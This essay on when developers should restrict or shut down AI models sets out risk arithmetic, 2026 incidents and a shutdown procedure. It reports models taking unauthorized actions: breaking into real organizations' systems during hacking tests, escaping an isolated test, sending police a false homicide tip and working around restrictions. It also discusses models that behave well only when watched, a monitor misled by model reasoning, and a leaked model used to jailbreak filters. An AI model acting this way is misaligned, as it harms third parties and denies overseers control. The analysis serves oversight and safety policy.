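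Claude gained many of them in 2026. Of the subscribers YipitData tracks who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December, 24.7% were paying only for Claude by the end of June, and 5.0% only for ChatGPT. The Next Web (2026) reports that Claude's paying consumers grew by roughly 75% between January and mid-May. But sign-ups jumped in March, after Anthropic publicly refused to let the Trump administration use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. GPT-4o's removal in February may have contributed, but these figures can't show by how much. Users who switched to Claude also didn't obviously move to a less safe service.

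People attached to a particular companion instead try to take it with them. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) reports that users began "porting" companions to other platforms after the GPT-5 update, treating a companion as a set of traits that did not depend on any one company. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o shortly before it was permanently removed from ChatGPT. Teenagers have done similar things on companion apps. One quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters.

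*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) followed users in China whose companions were disrupted by new national rules. Some moved to other platforms, and others rebuilt their companions through an API or on their own computers. The results often disappointed them. One user found that the companion "felt like someone different rather than the one I knew".

The most worrying move for safety is to a home computer, where no company can monitor, correct or withdraw the model. But running a model there takes skill and effort, so probably few people do it, and those few may be especially attached. A legacy menu only postpones their decision unless the developer uses the time to offer something they will accept.

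These accounts show where some people went, but not how many went there or whether they came to more harm. A developer could find out at little expense by asking departing subscribers which product they plan to use next and surveying those who agree three months later. If a company defends a profitable menu by citing the dangers of its competitors' products, it should be able to produce that evidence.

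## Deciding when a model must be shut down completely

A restriction that ends 99% of a model's use can greatly reduce the harm from sycophancy, which does a little damage in each of many conversations. But it may be far too weak when a single event would be a disaster, such as the model helping one person make a biological weapon. The developer then needs to estimate the chance that the disaster happens even once.

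### One disaster in a million uses

Let p be the chance that any one use causes the disaster, and N the number of uses. If the uses are independent, the chance that every one of them passes safely is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The table shows the result when p is one in a million.

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 10 million | Over 99.99% |
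| 1 million | 63% |
| 100,000 | About 10% |
| 10,000 | About 1% |

If a developer ends 90% of a model's ten million uses, a disaster is still more likely than not. Ending 99% leaves about a 10% chance of disaster, which is far too high if the disaster is a pandemic.

The number of uses also grows for as long as the model runs. If the remaining users make 100,000 requests a month, they reach a million in ten months, and the chance rises to 63%. Cutting the number of users therefore mostly gives the developer more time, which helps only if the developer uses it to lower p.

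Safeguards can lower p directly without taking access away from anyone. A filter that stops 99% of the dangerous answers makes ten million uses about as risky as 100,000 unfiltered ones. But p is hard to measure. If a model passes n realistic tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, so showing that p is below one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. To keep the total risk under 1%, the developer would need about 300 such tests for every use it intends to allow. That is rarely practical, so to justify keeping the model in service, the developer also has to understand how the flaw works and why the safeguard stops it.

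### When failures share a cause

It is generous to assume that failures in different runs are independent. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. That is about 1 run in 23,500, but four of the six affected the same company because the fictional target in that test shared its name with a real website, so each repeat of the test could cause the same accident.

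The rate can also change greatly with the circumstances. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own hacking exercises with Claude Mythos 5 and deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's count covers a wider range of behavior, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a prediction for those 43 runs based on the rate of 1 in 23,500 would have been far too low.

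The formula fails altogether for a model that waits to cause harm until it expects to succeed. Such a model might behave well in a million conversations and cause harm in just one, so the number of users is a poor measure of the risk. The risk depends on whether any channel gives the model the tools and the opportunity to act. A developer that cuts off the public may remove only channels in which the model could do nothing but talk.

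The riskiest channel may be internal use at the developer, where AI agents work on the company's code and computers for long periods. Before letting more of its staff use an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, as an agent, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour safety review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behavior appeared only after that review, in monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue.

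If a model may be waiting for an opportunity, the developer has to stop internal use too, or confine the model to isolated machines where researchers can study it.

### Why approved customers may have to lose access too

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the limits of an allowlist with an invented case. A company offers a very capable model, Model C, through its API, and for six months its filters prevent misuse. Then another company's powerful model leaks. People use the leaked model to develop prompts that get past Model C's filters, faster than the company can close the gaps. Model C then gives dangerous answers, including a process for developing airborne rabies.

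The company's systems automatically remove users caught attacking the filters, but many attacks go undetected. At an emergency meeting, the company considers keeping Model C available to pre-approved customers and to red-teamers, specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses. It rejects the idea because attackers could use the leaked model to hack into approved accounts and continue from there. It removes all access and gives safety-critical customers priority in moving to less capable systems or human operators.

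An allowlist records whom the company trusts, but someone else may be using a trusted person's account. This mattered less in O'Brien and colleagues' other hypothetical case, in which agents were destabilizing a small country's government. That harm depended on a large volume of requests, so the company could exempt emergency services from the new limit without much danger. With Model C, one stolen account could be enough to cause harm.

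The argument depends on the leaked model being good at breaking into accounts, which the case simply assumes. Even if it is, the company could invite a few red-teamers to work on isolated machines under its control, and it would probably need them to check any repair. The argument is stronger for ordinary customers, because the company has little control over how well they protect their passwords and API keys.

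The shutdown in this case is temporary. The company obtains a copy of the leaked model and uses it to train better detection systems. It then tests whether the problem is gone, perhaps with outside certification, and restores service if it is. A company that knows a complete shutdown can be part of a repair may find it easier to act early.

### What developers restricted after the 2026 incidents

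In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The disclosure prompted a review by Anthropic, which later found a fourth case that its first search had missed. AISI detected its own incident on July 28, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

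The main responses limited the conditions under which models ran during testing and training:

| Step | What it covered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stopped cybersecurity tests on July 23 | All of them | By August 31 it had resumed them with stronger isolation and live blocking |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments | Unreleased models | Most training had resumed by August 31, but some environments remained paused |
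| AISI changed its standard test setup | Internet access in cybersecurity tests | Access was no longer standard by October 23 |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access in October | All its internal evaluations | The suspension had no fixed end date |

No released model appears to have left service because of these incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, offering some models to selected partners first, and pausing some training, "but neither is stopping". The closest case to a withdrawal came that summer, when OpenAI temporarily paused an internal model that had acted without its users' authorization.

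Anthropic is confident in its released models because of their safeguards. The tests were deliberately run without these safeguards to measure what the models could do, and a configuration mistake left some supposedly sealed tests connected to the internet. In September, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth, and that a separate safeguard in Anthropic's programming tool would have blocked two of them. The company also considered the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

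That is a reasonable defense of Fable 5, but a much weaker one of Mythos 5, the version without hacking restrictions that Anthropic gives to selected partners. Anthropic asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, specify what the model may access and monitor each run. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that on August 31, a month after the first disclosure, the company was still developing similar rules for partners using Mythos 5. The case for a temporary restriction while the investigation continued was therefore strongest for Mythos 5.

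Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. On July 30 it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values or judgment. Six weeks later it judged the behavior misaligned, having found biased reasoning, in which Claude discounted evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. When the researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behavior changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

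In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict real-world behavior. Replacing Mythos 5 with its successor would probably reduce the danger, but a 30% rate is still too high to justify removing other controls.

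Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. AISI was more worried by what it saw in its own tests. According to The Record, it saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", although it also warned that its test design had partly enabled them. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that investigators found no real-world harm and that Anthropic kept its latest model out of AISI's pre-release tests. This removed an outside check soon after it had proved useful.

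In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, such as models working around restrictions on data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a false tip about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

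*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the cut will last until Anthropic is confident it can control its agents, which were searching for information online. The article also says Anthropic considers its safety training still insufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Customers use Claude for those tasks too. The October cases did far less damage than the summer cases, but they are harder to dismiss as products of an artificial hacking exercise.

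### Who can order a restriction or withdrawal

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to make a developer go beyond partial retirement, because since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on restricting, withdrawing and recalling models. The Next Web reported that month that a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

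The Commission does not appear to have forced any model off the market yet. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. An investigation may end without any restriction. The power to withdraw or recall applies to models on the European market, so it may do little about a model that a company uses only internally. This gap matters most for a model that might hold back harmful behavior until it has a good opportunity.

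*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals in the US Congress that would go further than current federal law by letting the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. None of the three had become law by December 4.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold Claude Fable 5 from foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to shut the model down temporarily for everyone.

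The government's reaction to the October disclosures was milder. Prokerala reported that the White House had directed AI companies to secure their systems, while the Serbian-language *Anthropic otkrio nove slučajeve neprimerenog ponašanja AI-ja, neki na državnim sajtovima* (2026) described a warning. Neither mentions an order to withdraw a model.

### People who depend on the model

An abrupt shutdown can hurt people too. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries, the sudden loss of a model could kill people or do serious economic damage. People attached to a chatbot may also suffer, and the Reddit data described earlier suggests that anxiety and loneliness rise after such losses. A developer that ignores these harms will sometimes shut down a model it should only have restricted.

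The harm from a shutdown can be weighed against the risk of keeping the model running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an immediate shutdown would kill ten people and the disaster would kill a million. If the shutdown removes the risk, it saves lives on average whenever the chance of disaster is above one in 100,000. Even for the smallest group of users in the earlier table, with 10,000 uses, the risk is about 1%, a thousand times that threshold. An abrupt shutdown is rarely justified for a sycophantic model, because a few more weeks of service do limited additional harm and give people time to prepare.

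Developers can prepare in advance to make a shutdown less disruptive. They can require hospitals and emergency services to keep a working fallback, such as a weaker model or trained staff, and test it regularly. They can also discourage dependence on models they do not yet understand. OpenAI may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice and advises most businesses not to rely on them for critical work. A developer could keep a model with uncertain risks in preview for longer.

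Acting early also helps. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that invented facts, after three days. Few other products had come to depend on either model. If a developer waits a year for certainty, shutdown may become much more harmful.

### A procedure for moving from restriction to shutdown

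The developer should decide before release what findings will trigger a restriction, and what further findings will trigger a shutdown. These could serve as a starting point:

| Finding | Immediate response | When to shut the model down |
|---|---|---|
| The model does moderate harm in many conversations | Move users to a safer model and limit the old one | Harm stays above the agreed level at the review date |
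| One answer could help cause mass deaths | Block that ability for everyone | Attackers keep getting through, or the block cannot be tested |
| The model takes harmful actions without authorization | Remove its tools and network access in every channel, including internal use | It does so again, or monitors cannot reliably see what it does |
| The model appears to behave well only when it detects monitoring | Stop all use outside isolated research | Immediately, including internal use |

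The triggers for a complete shutdown should depend on what happened rather than why, because finding the explanation may take weeks. If Anthropic had waited to settle whether its July incidents were operational failures or misalignment, it would not have acted until September. Instead, it stopped the tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs.

One named person should have the authority to impose any of these measures, with a deputy who can act at night or on vacation days. In O'Brien and colleagues' cases, a security team that watches the model around the clock brings the problem to the company's chief information security officer. This is sensible because a product head has a commercial reason to wait. The restriction should take effect after a set time, perhaps 24 hours, unless the decision-maker has rejected it in writing. For failures that spread within minutes, software should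 impose the restriction automatically, and people can review it later.

That person also needs a complete list of the places where the model runs, including the app, the API, partners' clouds, customers' fine-tuned versions, dedicated capacity, research programs and internal agents. The developer should practice cutting off each of them, and keeping an approved group connected while everyone else loses access. If Anthropic had been able to limit access by nationality in June, most Americans could have kept Fable 5.

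The developer has to monitor the restricted model as closely as it monitored the original. It should check what the model does as well as the model's explanations. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A second person should also approve any decision to dismiss an alarm, because Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives.

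Every restriction needs a review date, no more than 30 days away for a severe risk. On that date the decision-maker should have to justify keeping the model running, with figures for harm, missed detections and remaining use. If nobody does, the model shuts down. This prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect.

The developer should also shut the model down before the review date if the restriction fails in a way that could recur, or if the developer loses track of who is using the model or can no longer estimate the risk. An outside body should confirm the repair before service resumes. Anthropic has asked METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate its incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. Such a review would be even more useful if the model stayed off until the reviewers finished.
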